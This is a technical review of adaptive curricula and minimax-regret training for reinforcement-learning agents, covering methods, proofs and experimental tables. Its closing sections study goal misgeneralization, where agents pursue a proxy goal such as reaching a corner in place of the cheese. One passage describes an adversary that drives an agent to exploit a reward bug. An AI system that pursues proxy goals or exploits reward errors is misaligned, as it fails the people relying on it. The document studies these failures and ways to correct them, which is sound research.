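In the key mazes, agents trained with replay solved 3% of the tests when levels were scored by positive value loss, and 84% when they were scored by the new regret estimate. Agents trained with uniform randomization solved 52%. A curriculum that targets the wrong levels can therefore do far worse than random sampling, and the choice of score can matter more than the procedure that uses it.

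No score was best in every environment. In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with maximum Monte Carlo than with the new estimate. Mead and colleagues suggest that favoring harder levels helps less when most solvable random levels are already hard. Sampling for Learnability almost completely failed in Sokoban, presumably because so many random puzzles are impossible that it found few the agent could solve even some of the time.

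The new estimate therefore makes regret worth reconsidering, but the evidence is not conclusive, especially since these were hand-designed tests rather than searches for each policy's worst levels. Mitsides and colleagues chose learnability instead for DiCode because of the findings in *No Regrets*. According to *TRACED* (2025), which proposes its own regret approximation, a method called CENIE combines regret with the novelty of a level.

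### When the learner is the problem

A better formula for estimating regret may not help if the value function gets worse during training. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. Over two billion environment steps, replay achieved a higher return than uniform randomization. But its value predictions were worse at ranking situations by how they would turn out, and replay uses these predictions to choose levels.

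In the most complex tasks, positive value loss stayed high although the agent rarely solved the chosen levels and their learnability was low. An agent with poor predictions selects poor levels and then has to learn from them, so agent and curriculum can make each other worse. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say that their measurements do not prove that replay causes the decline.

They then kept the same rule for choosing levels and changed only how the agent learns. They capped the size of the network's weights and had the value function predict a distribution over a set of possible returns instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved replay, ACCEL, Sampling for Learnability and uniform randomization, with the same number of environment steps. Some of a curriculum's apparent weakness may therefore be due to the agent.

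Training length also affected the results. When replay continued from two to five billion steps on the simplest tasks, the unmodified agent's return declined while the modified agent kept improving. Most of the difference between them appeared after two billion steps.

### Progress from easy to hard without a regret score

An adaptive curriculum does not always need to estimate regret. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes PATH, a method that starts with easy levels and makes them harder in small random steps. In a maze, each step adds one to five blocks. The agent moves on when its average return in the current level passes a threshold, and PATH abandons a sequence if the agent is stuck for too long. In a later phase, PATH uses positive value loss to decide where to concentrate practice.

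In the maze experiments, training ended before the second phase began, so PATH never used a regret estimate there. The table shows the share of 1,000 random levels that agents solved after 20,000 updates, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Mazes | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 95.0% | 1% |
| Replay | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | 99.4% | 11% |

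On random mazes, uniform randomization is only a few percentage points behind the other methods, but it fails more than twice as often, on 50 levels in 1,000 compared with 23 or 24 for the replay methods and 6 for PATH. In the walking task, most of the random terrain is too hard for every method, and the easy-to-hard order helps much more than it does in the mazes.

PATH switched to its second phase after about 8,000 updates on the walker, and the combination did better than either phase alone, so a score can still be useful once progress from random sampling slows. But PATH requires a designer who knows which changes make a level harder, and Liu and Chen did not compare it with Sampling for Learnability.

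### Equal updates, equal time and equal practice

Whether these comparisons are fair depends on what they hold constant. Both Mead and colleagues and Liu and Chen compare methods after the same number of policy updates. This ignores the computation needed to choose levels, and an update in PATH's second phase takes almost twice as long as one in the first. Obando-Ceron and colleagues hold environment steps constant when they compare the original and modified agents.

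Rutherford and colleagues did more than most to equalize tuning. They tuned the basic learning settings for uniform randomization and then used them for every method, which should favour the uniform baseline if anything. To tune the settings that control how levels are chosen in JaxNav, they used 60 runs for Sampling for Learnability, 90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL.

They also gave Sampling for Learnability fewer updates in single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, to compensate for the time it spends scoring levels. In Minigrid, the same number of updates took between 28 and 30 minutes with Sampling for Learnability, uniform randomization and the standard versions of replay and ACCEL. With four robots, the methods got equal numbers of updates, but on the same type of graphics processor a run took about 25 hours with Sampling for Learnability and 18 with ACCEL. The extra time may explain part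 of Sampling for Learnability's lead, but it can't explain why replay and ACCEL failed to beat uniform randomization.

Methods that train for the same amount of time can still use different numbers of simulator steps. In JaxNav, each refresh of the buffer takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 training updates that follow use about 6.6 million. In Minigrid, a refresh takes 50 million steps for every 6.6 million used in training. Scoring still takes only about 2 seconds, compared with 35 for training, because the program runs up to 25,000 levels in parallel and does not update the policy while scoring. In a slow simulator or on a physical robot, scoring could take longer than the training itself, and uniform randomization would have a much better chance of performing better in the same amount of time.

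## What the minimax-regret guarantee requires

At an equilibrium between the agent and a regret-maximizing adversary, the agent's regret is at most $r^*$ in every level, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. Mead and colleagues state the usual consequence, which is that the agent can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions and training reaches an equilibrium. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, if at all, and some shortfalls matter much more than others.

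### How much small errors cost

The following bound is not in the papers, but it follows from the equilibrium argument. Suppose training stops with a policy $\pi$ and an adversary that draws levels from a distribution $\Lambda$. Three numbers describe how far this falls short of the ideal:

- The agent's average regret on $\Lambda$ is at most $\delta$ above the lowest that any policy could achieve there.
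- No level has an estimated regret more than $\eta$ above the average estimate on $\Lambda$.
- In every level, the estimate is within $\mu$ of the true regret.

Then

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) \le r^* + \delta + \eta + 2\mu$$

To see why, take the level with the highest true regret. Its regret is at most $\mu$ above its estimate, which is at most $\eta$ above the average estimate on $\Lambda$. That average is at most $\mu$ above the true average regret, which is at most $\delta$ above the lowest average achievable on $\Lambda$. This lowest average cannot exceed $r^*$, because the equilibrium policy has regret at most $r^*$ on every level.

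With $\delta = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\mu = 0.03$, the largest regret is at most 0.13 above the minimum, so training does not have to be perfect. But $\mu$, the error in the regret estimate, has to be small in every level, not just on average. Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo can both estimate zero regret in a level that the agent always fails, even when the true regret is 1. Then $\mu = 1$, and if returns lie between 0 and 1, every policy satisfies the bound.

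The bound also applies only to the specified reward and to levels within the level space. If the reward is wrong or deployment brings situations outside that space, low regret in training may be weak evidence of good performance in deployment.

### What gradient training provably reaches

The original theory treats training as a game in which each player chooses from a finite list of options, possibly at random. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that in practice training adjusts the weights of neural networks in small steps. Regret has many local optima as a function of those weights, so training may converge to a poor solution or fail to converge. No one has proved that PAIRED's training finds the equilibrium of the finite game, and Monette and colleagues think it probably doesn't.

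They simplify the adversary. Instead of a network that builds levels, it is a list of probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_N$ over a fixed set of $N$ levels. If $s_i$ is the agent's regret in level $i$, the adversary maximizes

$$\sum_i y_i s_i + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i$$

The second term is an entropy bonus. With $\alpha > 0$, the adversary has exactly one best response to each policy and can approach it by gradient steps. The agent takes much smaller steps, so the adversary can stay close to its best response as the policy changes.

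Monette and colleagues prove that, for any $\epsilon > 0$, this procedure visits a policy at which the gradient of the agent's objective, computed against the adversary's best response, is smaller than $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, their bound on the number of iterations grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 16. The proof assumes bounded rewards, episodes of limited length and a smooth policy network. Every action and every level must keep some minimum probability, and the score must be true regret or negative return.

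This was the field's first convergence guarantee, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of minimax regret. A small gradient means only that small changes to the weights hardly help. An agent that reaches the goal once in a billion attempts can have a regret near 1 and still have a gradient close to zero, because its successes are too rare for a small change to matter.

The entropy bonus also changes the objective, so even a policy that minimizes the new objective exactly can have a maximum regret up to $\alpha \log N$ above the lowest possible value. With the values Monette and colleagues used for regret in Minigrid, $\alpha = 0.032$ and $N = 4{,}000$, this bound is about 0.27.

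Their practical version also drops several of the assumptions because they hurt performance. It uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, lets new levels replace old ones, and sometimes scores levels by learnability, which the theorem doesn't cover. It still did well in tests with ten training runs per method. In Minigrid, where true regret is computable, the regret version did much better than all the other methods on each policy's worst solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, the method clearly beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. Its runs there took about 3.5 hours each, compared with 2.7 for uniform randomization and 9.3 for Sampling for Learnability.

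### The last policy and the average policy

The theorem covers the best policy that training visits, which may not be the last one. It is hard to guarantee that the last policy converges, even in much simpler games. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers two players who repeatedly play a game defined by a table of payoffs, each learning separately from its own payoffs. The average of their strategies can approach equilibrium with an error that shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds, but no such method can guarantee a rate better than $T^{-1/4}$ for their latest strategies. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, instead of 4 times as many.

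The difficulty is that one player's equilibrium strategy can make all of the other player's options equally good. For example, if an agent guesses heads or tails with equal probability, its regret is the same whichever side a hidden coin shows, so the adversary has nothing to learn from. Close to equilibrium, the adversary has very little to learn from.

If the players can also observe the actions played, their latest strategies can do better. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves a bound that shrinks as $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of actions per player and $t$ is the number of rounds. The bound is useful only once $t$ exceeds $d$. In the maze game, $d$ is more than $10^{47}$ because every level is an action for the adversary.

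Averaging is difficult with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. The agent would instead have to store many earlier versions of itself and pick one at random for each episode.

### Searching a space too large to list

Even a perfect choice from a fixed list of levels protects only against levels on that list. For example, a list of 4,000 random mazes with 50 blocks each has about a 15% chance of containing the one-gap wall from the first section.

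Replay methods keep adding new levels, and ACCEL edits old ones, but no theorem bounds how much regret their searches miss.

Focusing on high regret can narrow the search. Liu and Chen argue that a regret-driven search does poorly early in training because it repeatedly explores variations of a few starting levels. Almost every level has high regret at that stage, so regret also can't identify which ones to discard, and the program may drop levels before the agent has learned from them. So their method starts with random paths and uses regret only later. An adversary therefore needs some of the breadth of uniform sampling to find the failures it is supposed to target.

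### When the reward is wrong in a rare level

Regret is calculated using the reward function that the designers wrote. Suppose a programming error gives the agent 5 points for bumping into a particular arrangement of walls that occurs in 1 of 100,000 mazes. Uniform training rarely visits such a maze. A regret-maximizing adversary that finds one will keep choosing it, because the agent could earn a return of at least 5 there but does not yet. The adversary stops favouring the maze only when the agent has learned to exploit the error.

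The equilibrium guarantee still holds in this example, but for the wrong objective. Targeting rare levels therefore makes a correct reward in those levels more important, but designers are least likely to have checked them. Results on using minimax regret to counter proxy goals also depend on a correct reward.

### Two mazes that look the same

The policy can also be poor even when the guarantee holds. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-mazes, each a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn. One has its goal on the left and the other on the right, but they look identical to the agent. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

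If the agent turns left with probability $q$, its expected return is $2q - 1$ in the left maze and $1 - 2q$ in the right one. The best possible return in each maze is 1, so the regrets are $2 - 2q$ and $2q$. The larger of the two is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where both equal 1.

| Policy | Regret in the T-mazes | Largest regret in ordinary mazes | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves ordinary mazes | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
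| Guesses evenly, fails in ordinary mazes | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guesses evenly, solves ordinary mazes | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks the last two policies equally, although one of them cannot solve any ordinary maze. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze, because regret there is at most 0.9. The agent has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes and gets no practice on ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, but their theorem does not apply here because it assumes that a single policy can succeed in every solvable level.

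An identity from Abdel Sadek and colleagues separates the regret that training can remove from the regret that it can't. For a distribution of levels $\Lambda$,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi; \Lambda) = \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda) - V(\pi; \Lambda)\Big] + \min_{\pi'} \text{Regret}(\pi'; \Lambda)$$

The bracketed term compares the policy with the best single policy for the whole distribution, and the last term is the irreducible regret. In an even mix of the two T-mazes, turning left, turning right and guessing all have an average return of 0, so the bracketed term is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1. In an ordinary maze that the agent fails, the bracketed term is 0.9 and the irreducible regret is 0.

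An adversary that maximized only the bracketed term would choose the ordinary maze. But a program cannot calculate irreducible regret one level at a time. An agent that always turns left has no regret in the left maze, so the irreducible part appears only when the program considers look-alike levels together. Learnability doesn't avoid the problem either, because both T-mazes get the maximum score when the agent guesses left or right with equal probability.

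It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy can do well on all levels or because regret estimates are too inaccurate to identify the levels with irreducible regret. Better regret estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. Obando-Ceron and colleagues note that the way replay favors rarely solved levels in Kinetix resembles stagnation, but they did not show that the regret there was irreducible.

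### Refining the guarantee one group of levels at a time

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to continue training after the first equilibrium. They freeze the agent's behaviour in every history of observations and actions that the agent could encounter in the levels the adversary has used, and they bar the adversary from using those levels again. The agent and a new adversary then play the minimax-regret game on the remaining levels, and the process repeats until the adversaries have used every level. The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy.

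In the first round of the example, the agent learns to guess evenly in the T-mazes. In the second round, the adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, and the agent can change its behaviour wherever it can tell it is not in a T-maze. If the second round also reaches equilibrium, the agent solves the ordinary mazes and still guesses evenly in the T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues prove three properties of the process, provided that every round reaches equilibrium:

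- The policy remains a minimax-regret policy over the whole level space.
- Regret does not change in levels that earlier adversaries used.
- The largest regret among the remaining levels never rises.

The third property holds because the agent can always keep its previous policy. However, freezing can still prevent the agent from achieving the best possible result in the remaining levels if some of them look like earlier ones.

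The ReMiDi algorithm (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) approximates this with a single network. It first runs robust replay with one buffer for a fixed number of steps. It then starts another buffer and rejects any level in which the agent's whole episode could also have occurred in an earlier buffer's levels. The policy learns only from the parts of episodes that could not have occurred in those earlier levels.

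In experiments with both T-mazes and ordinary mazes, replay with perfect regret scores trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did better. The results were similar when the adversary could blindfold the agent, although replay's agents still solved many test mazes after training almost entirely blindfolded.

A game with 64 levers separates the two kinds of regret even more clearly. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, but doing so makes all rewards ten times as large. A random guess in a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7 and therefore a regret of about 19.7, while regret in a visible level is at most 2. Replay therefore trained its agents almost entirely on hidden levels, and they did not learn to pull the correct lever when it was visible.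 ReMiDi's agents did this perfectly, and they matched replay's agents on hidden levels, where both could only guess.

The last test used simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk while the adversary distorted its actions. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary hidden action. The table shows average returns over ten training runs for walking without distortions.

| Robot | Replay | Return-minimizing adversary | ReMiDi |
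|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain irreducible regret, so their results show that stagnation can happen and that ReMiDi can fix it, but don't measure how much ReMiDi would help in other environments. They also compared ReMiDi only with other adversarial methods, not with uniform randomization, which keeps drawing ordinary levels and would not stagnate in this way.

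The full procedure could need as many rounds as there are levels. In practice, Beukman and colleagues use a small number of rounds, such as four, and train each for a fixed time because they can't easily tell when a round has reached equilibrium. The procedure also requires information about which histories are possible in which levels. The program could calculate this exactly in the test environments, but a more complex simulator would probably need a learned model.

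### A coin that lands heads 90% of the time

ReMiDi keeps the even guess in the T-mazes, which is the right choice only if nobody knows how often each maze will come up. Suppose a policy must guess a hidden coin that lands heads 90% of the time in deployment. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Heads and tails are two levels that look the same to the policy. If it guesses heads with probability $h$, its regret is $1-h$ when the coin shows heads and $h$ when it shows tails.

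| Probability of guessing heads | Largest regret | Correct guesses in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |

Minimax regret selects a policy that guesses heads and tails with equal probability, which is right half the time. Uniform randomization at the true frequency of 90% heads produces a policy that always guesses heads and is right 90% of the time. The even guess is a reasonable hedge if the frequency is unknown or might change. If the frequency is known, using minimax regret means discarding that information and lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

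*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of distortion matters only for features the agent can't infer from its observations. If the agent could see the coin, the frequency of tails in training would not affect its best guess. The simplest correction is to take such features out of the adversary's control. For example, the adversary can still choose the maze, but the program tosses the coin with its true probabilities.

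In one test game, the agent has to cross up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns 3 when it is, while the banana is correct in the other 30% and earns 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an expected return of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

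After 200 million steps, uniform randomization had levelled off at a return of about 1.0 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. Robust replay did worse, and its curriculum kept switching which fruit was correct. Replay with the simple correction solved levels with more rooms and learned to choose the banana.

Replay's poor result seems to come more from training dynamics than from the minimax-regret objective. At equilibrium, an agent that can cross every room would choose the apple with probability 3/13 and earn an expected return of about 2.8 at the true frequencies. This calculation is not in the paper, but it suggests that an agent at equilibrium would have lost little return here and that training did not come close to the equilibrium.

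### Practising on ice without expecting it

Fixing the frequency is less useful when the agent needs practice with a rare hazard. A car that trains with a realistic amount of black ice hardly ever learns to handle it, while a car that trains mostly on ice may drive too slowly in fair weather.

Jiang and colleagues' method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the adversary choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it uses the episode's history to work out how likely each pattern of hidden ice would be if the track had come from the true distribution. It samples a pattern from these probabilities, carries out the agent's action on it in a second simulator, and updates the policy with the resulting reward and next state.

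In the coin example, the adversary could choose tails every time. But the agent's history reveals nothing about the coin, so the program would toss it again, using the true odds, before rewarding the guess. The agent would still learn to guess heads.

The accompanying theorem concerns expected return in each level, with hidden features weighted by their true frequencies given what the agent has observed. If the policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal on the levels with the highest regret, it is within $\epsilon$ of optimal in every level. Ordinary training at the true frequencies limits the shortfall from optimal only on average across levels. The theorem guarantees a sensible decision given the available information, but that decision can still turn out wrong. For example, the policy that always guesses heads fully satisfies the guarantee, even though it is wrong every time the coin shows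 tails.

To test SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues added invisible black ice to CarRacing. The ice rate, the probability that a given piece of track is icy, varied between training tracks and averaged about 6%. Only about 1 in 2,100 tracks had a rate above 40%. The table shows average returns on the Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs.

| Ice rate in the test | Uniform randomization | Robust replay | Replay with simple correction | SAMPLR |
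|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At an ice rate of 40%, agents trained with SAMPLR scored twice as much as agents trained with uniform randomization, and they did no worse under ordinary conditions. This is good evidence that targeting can improve performance in rare levels, although every method did badly on the iciest tracks.

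Ordinary robust replay did worse than uniform randomization at every ice rate. Its agents also encountered less ice during training, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so an agent that drives badly has more regret on them. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore doesn't automatically select rare hazards.

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any state, and the true frequencies or an estimate of them. In these experiments, the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. The analysis also assumes that the curriculum gives some probability to every level that can occur in deployment. Beukman and colleagues object that this may not hold, since an adversary can put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret.

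### Situations outside the level space

The minimax-regret guarantee covers only environments the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce ice, the adversary can't select an icy track, and the bound on regret doesn't apply to one. Uniform randomization is also limited to what the generator can produce. Skills may still carry over to other environments, as they did when agents trained on short random tracks managed the longer Formula 1 circuits. But the guarantee can't be used to predict how far skills will carry over, and ACCEL's agents rarely solved the largest test mazes.

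With a wider level space, the guarantee covers more situations, but the worst level is harder to find, and wrong rewards and irreducible regret are more likely. For each condition, the table separates what has been proved from what is approximated or assumed.

| Condition | Proved | Approximated in practice | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reaches equilibrium | Gradient steps visit a nearly stationary policy for a fixed list of levels (Monette and colleagues) | Other optimizers, changing buffers and a fixed training time | The final policy is close to minimax regret |
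| The adversary finds the worst level | A shortfall of $\eta$ raises the ceiling by at most $\eta$ | Random search, replay and editing | No much worse level remains undiscovered |
| Regret estimates are correct | Errors of up to $\mu$ in every level raise the ceiling by at most $2\mu$ | A second agent's returns or the agent's own predictions | Estimates are accurate even in levels that the agent always fails |
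| The reward is right in rare levels | Nothing | Nothing | The written reward matches the intended goal everywhere |
| Irreducible regret does not crowd out other levels | Refinement keeps the ceiling and never raises the largest remaining regret (Beukman and colleagues) | A few rounds of ReMiDi with one network | The program knows which histories each level can produce |
| Training does not distort the frequencies of hidden features | Near-optimal decisions in every level at the true frequencies (Jiang and colleagues) | Estimated frequencies or a learned model | The curriculum covers every level that can occur in deployment |
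| The level space covers deployment | Nothing about levels outside it | Broader level generators | Designers have included the situations that matter |

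## Training against wrong goals that show only in rare levels

An agent that can navigate every maze competently may still fail in rare levels because it heads for the wrong place. This can happen when it has learned a goal that matched the intended one in almost all of its training levels. The error hardly lowers its average return, so uniform training does little to correct it. But the agent's regret is high in the few levels where the two goals differ, and a regret-maximizing adversary searches for those levels.

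### A mouse that ignores the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, shown as a mouse, to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The same thing happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

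Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal, so it earns little reward. The reward was correct, since the mouse earned it only for reaching the cheese. But in training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same, so nothing favoured the first. The researchers consider this more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage pursuing a wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain one way AI models can become misaligned.

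It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape. For these agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from a first training stage also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

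Some variety in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. The mouse needed more variety. It kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared in quite a large region around the corner. In all these experiments, a person who already knew about the wrong goal chose what to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated whether an adversary can choose what to vary without knowing the wrong goal.

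### Levels that separate two goals

The analysis compares a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. The constant $C$ sets how large a loss must be to count. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the earlier formal definition by Langosco and colleagues does not specify what counts as low reward.

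A distinguishing level does not expose every policy with the wrong goal. For example, if the mouse is heading for the corner, it still collects the reward if it runs over the cheese on the way.

Let $a$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $b$ their share in deployment, with $a < b$. The worrying case is when $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ is close to 1, because the agent then sees almost no evidence against the wrong goal until it is deployed.

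### Two theorems about the wrong goal

In the first theorem, returns lie between 0 and 1, and uniform training stops at some policy whose average return is within $e$ of the best possible. If $a \le e$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than $bC$ of the achievable return there.

To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the arithmetic from the first section to a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level and, by doing so, loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is at most $a$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $b$ of the levels.

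The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within $e$ of the lowest possible, its average return in deployment is within $e$ of the best possible, whatever $b$ is. The agent sees the whole level here, so one policy can be optimal in every level, which makes the lowest possible maximum regret 0. A policy within $e$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $e$ in every level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most $e$.

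This second proof does not depend on the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers every proxy. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound weakens by an amount that depends on irreducible regret, which the refinement by Beukman and colleagues could address.

Take $a = 0.01$, $e = 0.01$, $b = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$:

| Policy | Average loss in training | Average loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy policy that uniform training may accept | At most 0.01 | More than 0.45 |
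| Any policy within 0.01 of minimax regret | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |

### The same tolerance is a harder target in the worst case

The comparison gives both objectives the same tolerance, which favours minimax regret. A maximum regret of 0.01 is much harder to achieve than an average of 0.01, which still allows complete failure in 1% of levels. The second theorem nearly restates its assumption, since a policy that does well in every level will also do well in the levels used in deployment.

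It is possible to work out how precise uniform training would have to be to give the same protection. By the $e/p$ bound from the first section, the average regret in the distinguishing levels is at most $e/a$. If deployment changes only the proportions of the two kinds of level, and not which levels occur within each kind, the loss in deployment is at most

$$\frac{b}{a} \cdot e$$

This bound is not in the paper. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.9$, the loss in deployment can be up to 90 times the average regret in training, so uniform training would have to reach an average regret of about 0.00011 to guarantee a deployment loss of at most 0.01. Even that would not be enough if deployment also favours particular distinguishing levels that were especially rare in training.

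So the practical question is whether it is easier to reduce the average 90-fold or to find high-regret levels and train on them. We cannot tell from the theorems, because they assume the adversary succeeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy is within $e$ of optimal under every possible distribution of levels only if it is within $e$ of minimax regret. Complete protection therefore requires reaching this target, whatever the training method.

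### How likely the wrong goal is

The first theorem shows only that uniform training can end with the wrong goal. Many other policies also come within $e$ of the best average, and perhaps nearly all of them go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which policies training tends to find.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the minimax-regret study, provide some evidence on this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained an agent in a small grid world where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random position in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later to go straight to the cheese. So the agent learned something like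 the corner goal first, even though that goal was wrong in most levels.

Their explanation is that learning starts with simple policies that have high regret and moves to complex ones with low regret. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their theory describes an idealized learner that prefers policies with a low value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $G$ is the policy's regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The complex policy takes over once the regret it saves, multiplied by $n$, outweighs its additional complexity.

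The paper does not apply this to rare levels, but doing so suggests that the wrong goal would last longer if its failures were rarer. A policy that seeks the corner has regret only in distinguishing levels, so its average regret is proportional to $a$. If $a$ is ten times smaller, the better policy needs more than ten times as many episodes to take over. Real training algorithms differ from the idealized learner, so this is at most a rough guide.

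### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested uniform randomization and two adversarial methods in three environments, each on a 13 by 13 grid that the agent sees in full.

| Environment | Common levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
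| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key helps when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

The share $a$ ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with additional runs at 0 and 1. The adversarial methods were robust replay, which repeats stored levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each method used one of two regret estimates. The realistic one subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. The idealized one uses the exact best possible return instead. A program finds this return by searching for shortest paths or, in Keys and Chests, by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

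Under uniform training, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, they still did well in the common levels, but in the distinguishing levels they used their skills for the wrong goal, reaching the corner or the dish or collecting too many keys.

This happened because the rare levels carried too little weight in training, even though the agents saw thousands of them. In the two cheese environments, the agents trained for 200 million steps, with 256 levels in each batch of 32,768 steps, or about 1.56 million levels in total. At $a = 0.01$, about 15,600 of these came from the generator that places the cheese anywhere, but agents in Cheese in the Corner still learned to go to the corner.

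The adversarial methods did much better. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact best returns was highly robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. At $a = 0.00001$, its random generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels during a whole run in either cheese environment.

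### How a few rare levels become many

In every setup except Keys and Chests with the realistic regret estimate, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than the random generator produced them. But the adversary's share of distinguishing levels fell as $a$ fell, whereas an ideal adversary would keep choosing them as long as the agent pursued the wrong goal. Replay can repeat a level only after the generator has produced it.

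ACCEL has the advantage of being able to copy levels. In the main experiments, its edits changed the walls or the mouse's starting position but never moved the cheese, so copies of a distinguishing level were nearly always distinguishing too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version that placed the cheese anew in each copy, at random with probability $a$ and in the corner otherwise. At $a = 0.01$, 99% of the copies of a distinguishing level would have the cheese back in the corner. This version was less robust, as one would expect if copying causes the improvement.

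Adversarial training can work even when the distinguishing levels don't cover every case. In one test, the generator placed the cheese only in a limited area around the corner. The adversarial methods still increased the share of distinguishing levels, and in some cases their agents could then find cheese anywhere in the maze. Uniform training did badly however large the area was.

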